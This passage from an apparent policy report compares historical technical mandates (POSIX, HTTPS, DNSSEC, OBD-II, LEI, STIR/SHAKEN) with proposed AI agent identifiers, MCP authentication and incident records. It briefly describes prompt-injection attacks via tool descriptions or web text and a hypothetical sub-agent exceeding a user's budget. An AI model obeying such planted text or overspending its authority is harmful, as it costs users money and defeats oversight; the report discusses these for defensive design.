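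The later USENIX article found similar pressures in data centres. POSIX has no functions for graphics processors and other accelerators, so programs must treat them as input and output devices. It also describes a single machine, whereas many modern services run on thousands. Linux has added faster ways to read and write data, some of which bypass the POSIX functions. Cloud companies offer incompatible interfaces, much as Unix vendors did before POSIX. The article concludes that the POSIX era is over. That is fair if it means that most programmers now write for other interfaces, but software still uses POSIX.

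POSIX is also too strict in requiring that every read after a write to a file return the new data. The Next Platform's *What's So Bad About POSIX I/O?* explains that this is manageable on a single computer with its own disk but very difficult for storage spread across a network. When POSIX was written, the requirement excluded few systems that anyone wanted to use. A specification can thus become too strong as the systems below the waist change, even if its text stays the same.

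### What IP does not check

The sender of an IP packet fills in the source address, and IP does not verify it. A 1989 paper by Steve Bellovin, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, explained how to exploit this. An attacker could send packets that seemed to come from a computer the target trusted, predict how the target would respond, and run commands on it without proving an identity. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris had released a self-replicating program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet.

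The internet's designers did not weigh security against simplicity. Clark's 1988 paper ranks their goals, beginning with survival when parts of the network fail, and the word "security" is not among them. In a commentary added in 2013, Clark finds its absence odd and struggles to reconstruct the designers' thinking. Clark's list of requirements for a future internet, drawn up around 2008, begins with security.

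A network operator can discard outgoing packets whose source addresses do not belong to its customers, but the operator pays for this filtering while it mostly protects people on other networks. The same mismatch has slowed most attempts to make the internet safer, in varying degrees.

### HTTPS took almost two decades

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or alter them. HTTPS adds encryption and a certificate, a signed file used to verify the website's identity. The technology was ready by the late 1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published the HTTPS standard in 2000. For years, however, websites used it mostly for financial transactions, where the payment-card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS.

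Bucknall and colleagues found that the obstacles were practical and economic. Certificates cost money, installing them was hard even for experts, and a site that did nothing suffered few direct losses. They attribute the eventual change to three developments:

- Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, made certificates cheaper and much easier to obtain.
- Browsers began to warn people who visited unencrypted sites.
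- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

These developments came close together, and Bucknall and colleagues do not try to separate their effects. The federal rule covered only the government's own sites, so it is unlikely to have directly caused most of the spread of encryption. The payment-card rules are a better test of a mandate on its own. They achieved encryption where they applied, but other sites did not follow for well over a decade.

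HTTPS should have been one of the easier protections to add. It sits above the waist and needs no change to IP. A site can adopt it without waiting for other sites, and visitors whose browsers support it are protected at once. Protections for systems that everybody shares have been harder to add.

### DNSSEC and RPKI

The Domain Name System (DNS) converts a name, such as that of a bank's website, into a numerical address. Someone who can forge the answer can send the bank's customers to another machine. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds a digital signature to each answer. It protects a lookup only if the owner of the name has signed its entries and the resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks the signature. The top level of DNS has been signed since 2010, according to Verisign.

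In 2025, 36% of users' lookups went through resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures, but only 7% of domains were signed. These figures come from CircleID, an internet industry site, which cites APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The signing figure better reflects what domain owners have chosen to do. Whisper Security, a vendor, found that 4.7% of 209 million domains were signed, as were 12.6% of those in its data that rank in the world's top million sites.

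Fewer queries get DNSSEC's full protection than meet either of its two conditions, a request for signature data and a signed domain. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports provisional data from a large public resolver run by Cloudflare. About 10% of the queries it received in September 2026 met each condition. If the two groups overlapped at random, about 1% of queries would have met both (10% of 10%), but only 0.54% were validated end to end, the strictest measure of protection.

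DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the owner has signed the domain and the visitor's resolver checks the signature, so owners and resolver operators each have a reason to wait for the other. Signing also creates a new way to fail. The registrar Realtime Register warned customers that from March 2026 DigiCert, a large seller of certificates, would refuse to issue one if it found DNSSEC errors, a risk only for owners who had turned DNSSEC on.

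Automation could remove much of this burden, and several national domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, already have it. But generic domains such as .com need permission to adopt it from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. APNIC attributes the delay to small differences between the national systems. The delay matters because .com alone has 42% of the world's domains.

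Routing has a similar gap. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, but BGP does not check whether a network is entitled to announce them. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), published in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage, and they blame organisational difficulties like those that slowed DNSSEC. A signed statement also has an effect only where other networks check it and reject announcements that contradict it.

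### The security debt of agent protocols

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond argue that protocols for AI agents may be building up the same kind of security problem. Protection becomes harder to add as more people depend on the insecure version, because the new version must then compete with an entrenched one or remain compatible with it. Their main example is MCP, the shared format for calling tools. By February 2026, about 15 months after its launch, MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of computers. If the argument is right, MCP's developers have much less time than the internet's did to correct mistakes while doing so is still easy.

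The history of authorisation in MCP shows how problems can build up when a standard initially leaves security out. Suppose an agent tries to read someone's online calendar. The calendar's server must check that the owner has agreed. MCP's first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, since it grew out of connecting tools on a user's own computer. In March 2025 the specification adopted OAuth, a framework in which the owner approves access on a login page and the agent's software receives a token instead of a password. The server must also identify the software making the request. For this, MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets the software register itself when it first connects, so nobody has to enter each program by hand.

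*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers let anyone use their tools without authentication. The researchers identified the live servers by sending MCP's opening message to 28,715 candidate addresses they had found through specialised search engines. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company and exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration.

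The researchers could fully test 119 of the servers with dynamic registration. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in the registration scheme itself. Some of these flaws could let an attacker intercept the code that grants access to an account. The sample contains only servers that used dynamic registration, so the percentage does not describe MCP servers in general. It may also overstate the problem among servers that use dynamic registration, because Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls. Still, a scheme that nearly every tested operator got wrong is probably too hard to implement safely.

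MCP's maintainers reached a similar view before the study appeared. In November 2025 they changed the preferred method to one in which the software identifies itself with a published description. They kept dynamic registration, which the new method was meant to replace, as a fallback so that existing software would continue to work. Operators who still offer the fallback must therefore keep maintaining and securing it.

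A second dispute concerned MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes the command for starting such a server directly to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the settings could run any program. One proposed remedy was to start only servers with a verified description, which would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its author published one. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy and that application developers are responsible for protecting them.

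Bucknall and colleagues claim to have found the conditions for a security debt in MCP, not to have measured one. These two episodes support that claim. In each, a better design would have broken existing software, and the old behaviour did not disappear.

The comparison with the internet is weaker for another class of attacks, which feed an agent misleading text, for instance in a tool's description. These attacks exploit a weakness in the AI model that no change to MCP would fully remove. Developers can update a model without persuading thousands of server operators to act, although an update can also introduce new weaknesses.

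### The case for adding security later

Systems Approach argues that security in the original internet design would probably have missed many real threats and made IP harder to adopt, although many internet pioneers regret leaving it out. It recommends agreeing on the least controversial minimum and leaving the rest until people understand it. Security came later, above the waist, with TLS, the encryption protocol that HTTPS uses.

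There is some evidence for this. If people doubted that TCP would fit on a personal computer even without security, a version with cryptography would have met more resistance. In a more recent example, MCP's maintainers added dynamic registration, a security measure, just four months after launch. It suited implementers badly and then became hard to remove. Adding security early does not help much if the designers choose the wrong mechanism and cannot withdraw it.

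But Systems Approach relies on TLS, an example that favours its argument for waiting. A browser and a website can agree to encrypt their traffic whatever the rest of the internet does. Nobody can protect the directory or the routing system this way, because that protection depends on what others do. The argument is therefore strong for functions that two parties can add between themselves and weak for functions that need nearly everyone to take part.

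### Safety functions that are costly to add late

The same distinction applies to an AI safety interface. A thin first version can safely leave out encryption, analysis tools and optional fields. A regulator and a developer can decide at any time to encrypt the incident records they exchange. Investigators can improve their analysis tools without asking developers to change anything. A later version of the format can add an optional field, provided that older software ignores fields it does not recognise.

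Proof that an agent's label is genuine is much harder to postpone. Suppose banks accept labels without proof for five years, and then a new version of the standard adds a digital signature. Most agents will not have one at first. A bank that refuses unsigned labels will lose legitimate customers, but if it accepts them, a fraudster can easily evade the check by copying a label and leaving out the signature. Developers also have little reason to add signatures while banks accept labels without them. Signed statements about where a model came from would have the same problem.

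Other information cannot be added later. If a developer did not log what an agent did, or someone modified a model without recording the steps, no later standard can recover that information. Lawmakers who expect to need such records must require developers to keep them from the start, even if they put off choosing a format for sharing them.

For these functions, the preference for a weak layer can be misleading, because it is based on which developers a requirement would exclude now and not on how hard it would be to impose the requirement on many more of them later. There is therefore a strong case for including signatures and record-keeping in the list of necessary uses from the beginning. The case for including a particular signing method is weaker, since the first choice may be as poor as dynamic registration was. A law could require proof of identity, leave the method to a technical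 standard that others can revise, and set a date after which nobody may accept the old method. ARPANET's operators did much the same when they retired NCP, and even their exceptions had expiry dates, but they had only about 250 machines to convert.

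## When has a government mandate for a thin interface worked?

The US government could retire NCP because it controlled the network, so the better precedents for an AI safety law are rules that governments imposed on other people's products. A diagnostic port in cars and an identifier for parties to financial trades became nearly universal where the rules applied. Two US purchasing rules for computer systems led to many certified products but much less use. After five years, a scheme for signing telephone calls has reached a little over half of them, and Americans still receive billions of robocalls a month.

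### GOSIP, a rule about buying

The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards were the official rival to TCP/IP. Two international bodies, ISO and CCITT, developed them, and Bucknall and colleagues list the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC among their backers. In September 1986 the US National Bureau of Standards (later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) held the first meeting to plan a Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). Participants included 19 government organisations, according to *History of Computer Communications*. The profile was a selection of OSI protocols that federal agencies would have to specify when they bought network equipment. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted it as a standard on 15 February 1989 and began enforcing it on 15 August 1990. It applied to all new networking products and services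 and to major upgrades.

Even the internet's own engineers prepared for OSI. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), published the month enforcement began, described how the Internet Engineering Task Force would help integrate OSI into the internet.

But the rule covered only what agencies bought. Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a message to the internet history mailing list, quotes a history of the period which says that many administrators resisted the policy and kept running TCP/IP, which the mandate did not prohibit. In the same thread, Andy (2022) felt sure that one GOSIP plan was shelved once it had met the requirement to have a plan. Crocker (2022), who managed engineers building both OSI and TCP/IP software in the late 1980s, recalled that Europe was the centre of OSI advocacy but also a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue. These are recollections from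 more than thirty years later, but they are consistent with the government's revision of the standard in 1995 to let agencies buy TCP/IP.

Bucknall and colleagues attribute OSI's failure to committees that tried to complete the specifications before anyone had working software. The committees also had to reconcile so many national and commercial interests that the results were too complex to implement consistently. By the early 1990s, many of them were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. An agency that moved to OSI early would also have had to run both systems or cut itself off from colleagues who had not moved.

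A lack of certified products was probably not the main obstacle. NIST's register of products that had passed GOSIP conformance tests eventually ran to about forty pages. A conformance test checks a product against the text of a standard, and two products can both pass without working well together. NIST listed separate test suites for interoperability.

GOSIP is an imperfect test of a thin mandate because it specified protocols for several layers at once. The NIST revision, FIPS 146-1, kept all of the original protocols and added more. A rule requiring a single small format might have met less resistance, but it would have had the same loophole if it had required agencies to buy compliant products but not to use them.

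### POSIX certificates for Windows NT

POSIX was a more promising candidate for a purchasing rule because it described functions that working Unix systems already had. The federal version, FIPS 151, required certain government purchases to conform to it. NIST's *Portable Operating System Interface (POSIX)* (1993) set out the FIPS 151-2 edition. Microsoft's new operating system, Windows NT, had a different interface and would have been ineligible for some federal contracts without POSIX support, so Microsoft added a separate component, the POSIX subsystem.

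Microsoft's *POSIX Compatibility* lists what a certificate required. The system had to support every function in the core standard, POSIX.1. The vendor had to document how its product conformed, and the product had to pass NIST's test suite. Windows NT 3.51 met these requirements and received its certificate.

The certificate soon mattered in a dispute over a US Coast Guard contract for standard workstations, which Unisys had won with a bid that offered NT. Two competitors, C3 and Tisoft, protested that NT did not meet all the mandatory POSIX requirements. The board that heard contract disputes rejected the protest, as Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions* (1995) explains.

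But a program needs more than POSIX.1 to be useful. NT came without a POSIX command line and with almost none of the usual Unix commands, because these belonged to a second standard, POSIX.2. The government adopted that standard separately, in a notice published seventeen months after FIPS 151-2 (Federal Register, 1994). NT's subsystem also lacked sockets, the functions Unix programs use to communicate over a network. Route Fifty's *Microsoft aims to fix up NT for buyers of Posix* (1996) valued the Coast Guard contract at $280 million and described an add-on from Softway Systems, called OpenNT, that would supply the missing parts.

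Microsoft delivered what the rule specified, and the rule changed the design of a major commercial product, so the common description of NT's subsystem as compliance on paper is a little unfair. The fault lay in the list of necessary uses. If the government wanted to move whole Unix applications to whichever system was cheapest, POSIX.1 was insufficient in Beck's sense, and testing against POSIX.1 could not have revealed the gap.

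An AI purchasing rule could fail in the same way. Suppose a government buys only agents that "support" a standard incident record. A developer could add an export function that produces a valid file, pass the test and win the contract, and the agency might never switch the function on. A contract that required the developer to deliver records every month would be harder to satisfy with an unused feature, but someone would have to read the records.

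### The port under the dashboard

Carmakers began putting computers in engines before they had a common way to read them, so a garage that repaired several makes needed several tools. California's air regulator required basic self-diagnosis from the 1988 model year, then wrote a second generation of on-board diagnostics rules, called OBD-II. Federal rules extended similar requirements to all new cars and light trucks from the 1996 model year.

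OBD-II requires a 16-pin connector near the driver's seat, a warning light, and a common set of fault codes for problems that affect emissions. The code P0301 means that cylinder 1 is misfiring, whatever the make of car. Manufacturers define most of the codes that start with P1. This combination of a fixed core and a private extension resembles POSIX with its ioctl function, except that regulators decided which emissions faults had to appear in the core. A carmaker therefore could not satisfy the rule by giving a misfire a private code.

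The first version let carmakers choose among several electrical signalling methods, so a universal tool had to understand them all. From the 2008 model year, US rules required one method, known as CAN. Regulators had started with a weaker requirement that suited existing designs and tightened it once the industry's designs had changed. They could do this without affecting older cars because each rule applied only to new ones.

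The mandate was simple to enforce because a manufacturer cannot legally sell a new model in the United States without an emissions certificate, and a working diagnostic system is a condition of getting one. Many states later began plugging a reader into the port at emissions inspections, so an owner who ignored the warning light could fail. The port was useful to mechanics from the beginning because one tool could now read the basic faults of every make. The connector cost very little compared with the car.

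But OBD-II requires extensive monitoring as well as a standard connector. For instance, a car must test its own catalytic converter and, in many cases, warn the driver before emissions exceed one and a half times the legal limit. Lawmakers who cite OBD-II as a model for AI incident records should account for the burden of this monitoring as well as the thin interface.

#### What Volkswagen's port did not report

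The port also provides only the results that the manufacturer's software produces. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Nearly 600,000 cars in the United States had such software. The diagnostic system did not flag the reduced controls as a fault, because the engine was running as programmed, so the cars could pass inspections that relied on the port.

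Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them. They published their results in 2014. Regulators then repeated and extended the tests, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

OBD-II still helps mechanics find misfires, but it was never designed to catch a dishonest manufacturer. The Volkswagen scandal shows the limit of a standard format. The port made the company's data easy to read but no more accurate, and the fraud was discovered through a measurement that bypassed the port. An AI incident record written by the developer's own software would have the same limit.

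### No identifier, no trade

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators and trading partners struggled to work out who had lent how much to which part of it. Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries, and different databases recorded the same company under different names. The G20 governments responded by backing the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a worldwide code that identifies the parties to financial transactions.

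The LEI is a 20-character code. The last two characters are check digits, calculated from the others, which catch most typing errors. The code contains no information about the company, but anyone can look it up for free in a public database to find the company's official name, its address and, where the company has reported them, its parent companies. Competing organisations issue the codes under the supervision of a non-profit foundation, usually for less than $100 a year.

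The first LEIs appeared in 2012, at about the time US regulators began requiring them in reports of derivatives trades. In January 2018 the European Union went further and forbade investment firms to carry out reportable trades for clients that were eligible for an LEI but had none, a rule known in the industry as "no LEI, no trade". Many clients were not ready, so the European securities regulator allowed a temporary exception, like ARPANET's in 1983. For six months, firms could trade for such clients if they applied for LEIs on their behalf.

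The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, reviewed the results in 2019 and counted 1.4 million codes. The code covered nearly all derivatives trades in many of the board's member countries. Outside the financial markets, only a few per cent of eligible organisations had one, even where adoption was highest. The total has since passed 2.5 million, still a small fraction of the world's companies. Most companies without a code have never needed to make a trade that someone would refuse for lack of one.

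The records also become outdated. The holder must pay each year to renew the code and confirm that its details are correct, and in the early 2020s roughly a third of all codes had lapsed. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but nobody has recently checked the address or the owners. Codes lapse partly because European firms must check that a client has a code before they trade, but may keep trading for a client whose code has lapsed. Companies therefore have much less reason to keep the record up to date than to obtain the code.

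The LEI is therefore an encouraging precedent for naming the accountable party behind an AI agent, perhaps with the same code, but it also shows the risk of relying on the record linked to that code.

### Signing telephone calls

A caller can supply a false number to caller ID, just as a sender can put a false source address on an IP packet. The US telephone industry set up STIR/SHAKEN in 2018 to address this. Congress required it in the TRACED Act of 2019, with a general deadline of 30 June 2021 and extensions for small companies and older equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, enforces the requirement.

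The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The caller's telephone company decides how much it knows about the caller and chooses one of three attestation levels.
2. It attaches a signed message to the call, containing its own name, the caller's number and the level.
3. Any companies that carry the call along the way pass the message on.
4. The recipient's company uses a public key to check the signature, and can take the result into account when it decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

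Level A means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but has not verified their right to use the number. Level C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad. An A rating therefore does not show that the caller is honest, since a fraudster calling from a properly acquired number can qualify for one.

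A company needs a certificate to sign calls, and an industry board sets the rules for getting one. The board (STI-GA, 2026) argues that industry control lets the scheme change quickly, and it removed and added many companies in 2025 after FCC orders. Certificates also expire, so each company must prove again that it is entitled to sign.

#### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls that month carried a signature when they reached the recipient's telephone company, and 33.8% were signed at level A. The data come from hundreds of telephone companies that buy TransNexus' software, so they may not represent the whole country. The signed share was the highest since TransNexus began publishing figures in April 2021, but it had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025.

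Many signatures are lost on the way because the scheme works only on networks that use internet technology. If any part of the route uses older equipment, the signature is lost. If calls make three hops between companies and each hop preserves 80% of signatures, only about 51% of calls arrive signed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if the first company signs every one. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports a gap in signed traffic between the largest companies and smaller ones, and warns that this gap is undermining progress against robocalls.

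Some of the loss may be deliberate. Business groups told the FCC that scammers choose routes over old equipment to strip out the signatures. The FCC did not establish how often this happens, and companies also choose routes to save money. In May 2026, the FCC proposed banning companies from intentionally using such a route when they could use one that preserves the signature.

#### When the signer has a reason to lie

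The signatures that do arrive are not always accurate. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 calls that displayed a false number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had level A or B.

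The company that signs a call earns money from carrying it, so it has little reason to question a customer who makes many calls. TransNexus ranks signing companies by the share of their calls that are robocalls. The ten with the highest shares gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026, down from 89.4% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

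The levels still give some indication of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026 robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with level A, 3.8% of those with level B and 7.8% of those with level C. A signature also identifies the company that signed the call, even when the level is false, which helps investigators trace the call. One firm that studies illegal calls told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces.

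#### What happened to robocalls

Americans received about 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the most in a year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). The count comes from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app, and includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49%. But YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put the total for the previous twelve months at 48.7 billion, the lowest twelve-month figure since November 2022.

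It is hard to credit the signatures with this decline. The share of calls arriving signed was at its low point in September 2025, and robocalls reached a recent low a month later. Both have risen since, robocalls by about 15%. These figures don't support the claim that more signatures have meant fewer robocalls. They also can't show that signing has no effect, because they come from different vendors, and because companies also block calls and regulators prosecute callers.

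Five years after the deadline, the FCC is still building the checkpoint that the LEI had on the first day of the European rule. A telephone company may accept calls directly only from companies listed in an FCC database, but a listed company can still send unsigned calls. The database contains more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), and the FCC is trying to stop companies it has removed from registering again. In May 2026 it proposed requiring companies to block unsigned calls that arrive over internet technology, with exceptions for emergency services and calls entering from abroad. In November it also voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications firms from direct access to US numbers, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?*

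### Conditions for a workable mandate

| Mandate | Working system before the duty | What the checkpoint tests | Who gains at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOSIP | Few mature products, and TCP/IP already in use | Whether purchase documents specify OSI | Hardly anyone | Agencies kept TCP/IP |
| FIPS 151 | Yes | Whether the product has a certificate | Vendors seeking contracts | NT qualified without tools that buyers needed |
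| OBD-II | Partly | Whether a new model meets the rules; later, what the port reports | Mechanics and inspectors | In all new US cars, but blind to dishonest software |
| LEI | Yes, for about five years before the European rule | Whether the client has a code | Banks and regulators | Nearly complete in derivatives, rare elsewhere, often lapsed |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Yes, on newer networks | Whether the telephone company is on a list | Investigators | 54.8% of calls arrive signed, some with false levels |

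The presence of a checkpoint best distinguishes the mandates that worked from those that failed. Carmakers and traders could not do business without complying, whereas a federal office could buy OSI equipment and leave it unused. The ARPANET changeover also fits this pattern, because the network's switches could reject the old protocol. Companies tended to do what the checkpoint tested and little more. Microsoft obtained the certificate, Volkswagen passed the laboratory test, and many LEI holders let their records lapse once they had a code. If this pattern holds for AI, what companies do will depend more on how the test is worded than on how the duty is worded.

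A mandate seems to need a standard that works well enough for willing companies to comply, but that is not enough. OSI had no settled, widely used software when its mandate began. POSIX did, but NT's buyers still had to look elsewhere for basic tools. The standard can be incomplete at the start, since OBD-II's regulators allowed several signalling methods for more than a decade.

Low cost probably helps, although the cost measures in the five cases are not comparable. An LEI costs less than many companies spend on a single legal letter. Signing calls is also cheap for a company with a modern network, but a company with old equipment may have to replace it first. An average cost can obscure this difference, and the companies with the highest costs may carry most of the unsigned traffic.

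An immediate benefit helps adoption, as it did with mechanics who wanted the diagnostic port, but a checkpoint can take its place. Few trading companies wanted an LEI for its own sake, and they bought one because their banks would otherwise have turned them away. But adoption then stops where the checkpoint stops. When the payment-card industry required HTTPS for transactions, the rest of the web stayed unencrypted. Weak enforcement is especially damaging for STIR/SHAKEN because the company that must do the checking gets the caller's money, while the benefit goes to whoever answers the phone.

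These judgements rest on five cases, chosen because they are well known and close to the subject, and other rules might not fit the pattern. The two clearest successes each had a strict checkpoint, low costs and a functioning system, so they don't show how much each condition contributed. The claim that a mandate needs some kind of checkpoint has the most support, and the claim about cost has the least.

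The three candidates for an AI safety layer differ in whether a counterparty can enforce them by refusing to deal. A bank can refuse an agent without an identifier, much as it refuses a client without an LEI. A company that hosts or buys models can refuse one without provenance metadata. Nobody can check for a missing incident record in the same way, because an incident that a developer conceals looks the same as one that never happened. A regulator could make a reporting system a condition of sale, but this would test only whether the system exists, not whether the developer uses it honestly. To find missing reports, the regulator would need other evidence, such as banks' records of misdirected payments.

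## What must an agent identifier contain?

Before a bank can refuse agents that have no identifier, it has to know what the identifier should name. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) names a company. An identifier for an AI agent making a payment could name at least five things: the model, the software built on it, the running instance, the user who gave the instruction or the party accountable for the result. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of this problem at IETF 127, the Internet Engineering Task Force's November 2026 meeting, where engineers conceded that they had not always distinguished a program's identity from that of one running copy.

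### A flight over budget

Suppose Maya asks a travel program to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for no more than $500. A small company, TripCo, wrote the program and runs it on a language model rented from a large AI developer. The program starts an instance to handle Maya's request, and that instance starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to book the flight. The sub-agent buys a non-refundable business-class seat for $1,300.

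| Party | What it has to decide | What the label must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Whether to sell the seat, and whom to contact in a dispute | The instance that booked, and the accountable party |
| Bank | Whether to pay | The instance, and Maya's permission for it to spend |
| Maya | Which agent to stop | Both instances |
| Investigator | Whether the same fault affects other customers | Both instances, the software and the model version |

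The model's name helps only the investigator, since thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model. If the airline had only the software's name, it could complain to TripCo but could not say which of that day's bookings it meant. An instance label would identify the booking. It can also be used to look up everything else in the table, as long as TripCo records which user, software and model belong to each instance. The main reason for labelling instances is that nobody can get from a model's name to Maya's booking.

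The label need not include Maya's name. The airline asks for it on the booking form because she is the passenger, and the bank knows her as the account holder. More generally, Flanagan points out that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

### An identifier with information attached

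*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for instance labels. It defines an instance roughly as one user's continuous session with an AI system, so two people using the same chatbot are dealing with two instances. Each "ID" contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters that refers to the instance. The attributes are any other information that might help someone deal with it, such as safety certificates, test results, past incidents, the instructions it is running under or the other agents it has started. Some attributes describe one instance, while others apply to every version of a system. The paper's analogy is an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one plane but leads to records about that plane and its type.

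Chan and colleagues expect three main uses. Someone about to deal with an agent could check its certificates, an investigator could find out whom to investigate, and anyone could learn whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They also see a use for links between instances. If a user tells one agent to run an influence campaign and it starts a separate agent for each target, links back to the first agent would help investigators see that it is a single campaign. In Maya's case, without such a link, the airline's records would show only the label of a sub-agent that may have existed for less than a minute.

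Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments rather than a mandate. They would focus on areas where agents can do a lot of damage, such as financial transactions, and they want services to stay open to agents without IDs. They acknowledge risks to privacy and security, and leave open what happens when one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and offers it to users. Maya's booking already involves such a chain. The AI developer and TripCo may each keep their own label for the same session, and someone would have to match them.

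A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), separates an agent's ID from "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Binding does not require anyone to publish the owner's name, just as everyone can see a car's number plate but only the registry connects it to an owner. The paper also concedes that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even its first adopter. This coordination problem is the strongest justification for a mandate.

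### From a label to a credential

Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks on agent IDs. An attacker could change an ID on its way to the recipient, which ordinary encryption between the two computers prevents. An attacker could also forge an ID in another issuer's name, but checking the issuer's digital signature exposes the forgery. Finally, because anyone can copy a string of characters, an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the agent needs a secret that it can use without revealing.

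Engineers already have most of the parts, because cloud companies have long needed to identify running programs, which they call workloads, to one another. SPIFFE is a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and an IETF working group called WIMSE is developing standards for workloads that operate across several systems. OAuth, the framework that MCP adopted for access to accounts, handles permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, treat an agent as a workload whose behaviour depends at least partly on an unpredictable decision process. For Maya's agent, the parts could fit together as follows:

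1. **Issue.** TripCo's identity server checks that the new instance is running where it should be and gives it a unique label.
2. **Binding to a key.** The instance's software generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the server, which signs a short-lived credential containing the label and the public key.
3. **Presentation.** When the instance contacts the airline, its software sends the credential and signs the request with the private key.
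4. **Verification.** The airline checks TripCo's signature on the credential, then uses the public key to check the signature on the request.
5. **Delegation.** The sub-agent receives its own label and keys, with a permission no wider than that of the agent that started it.
6. **Revocation.** TripCo stops renewing the credential or publishes a notice that it is no longer valid.

#### Stolen credentials

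Many agents use bearer tokens instead of private keys, and anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that agents carry tokens and similar keys across many networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard, under which the software signs a short statement with its private key for every request. The statement includes the web address, the time and a single-use number. A thief who copies the token cannot sign a new statement. The following month, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

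A private key does not stop anyone from misleading an agent. If text on a website persuades Maya's sub-agent to buy the expensive seat, the sub-agent signs the purchase with its own key and passes every check. The identifier is accurate and will help an investigator, but the airline gets no warning.

#### Trust between strangers

The airline also needs a reason to trust TripCo's signature. This is simple within one company, where the same administrators run both sides, but strangers need a third party that both recognise. One approach uses verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to anyone. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the LEI, supports a signed version called the vLEI. LEIs are public, so anyone can quote a company's code, but only the holder of the right key can present its vLEI. TripCo could use one to vouch for its identity server. A private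 individual such as Maya cannot get an LEI, so the vLEI suits agents only when an organisation is the accountable party.

#### How quickly a credential should expire

Short-lived credentials let TripCo cut off an agent sooner, but the agent must renew them more often. If a malfunctioning agent makes a payment every ten seconds and its credential lasts an hour, it can make up to 360 more payments after TripCo decides to stop it. A credential that lasts five minutes reduces this to 30, but an agent that works for a month then has to renew it 8,640 times. Alternatively, TripCo could publish a status list with one bit for each credential. A list covering a million credentials takes only 125 kilobytes before compression, but only services that check the list are protected.

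### Who exceeded the budget?

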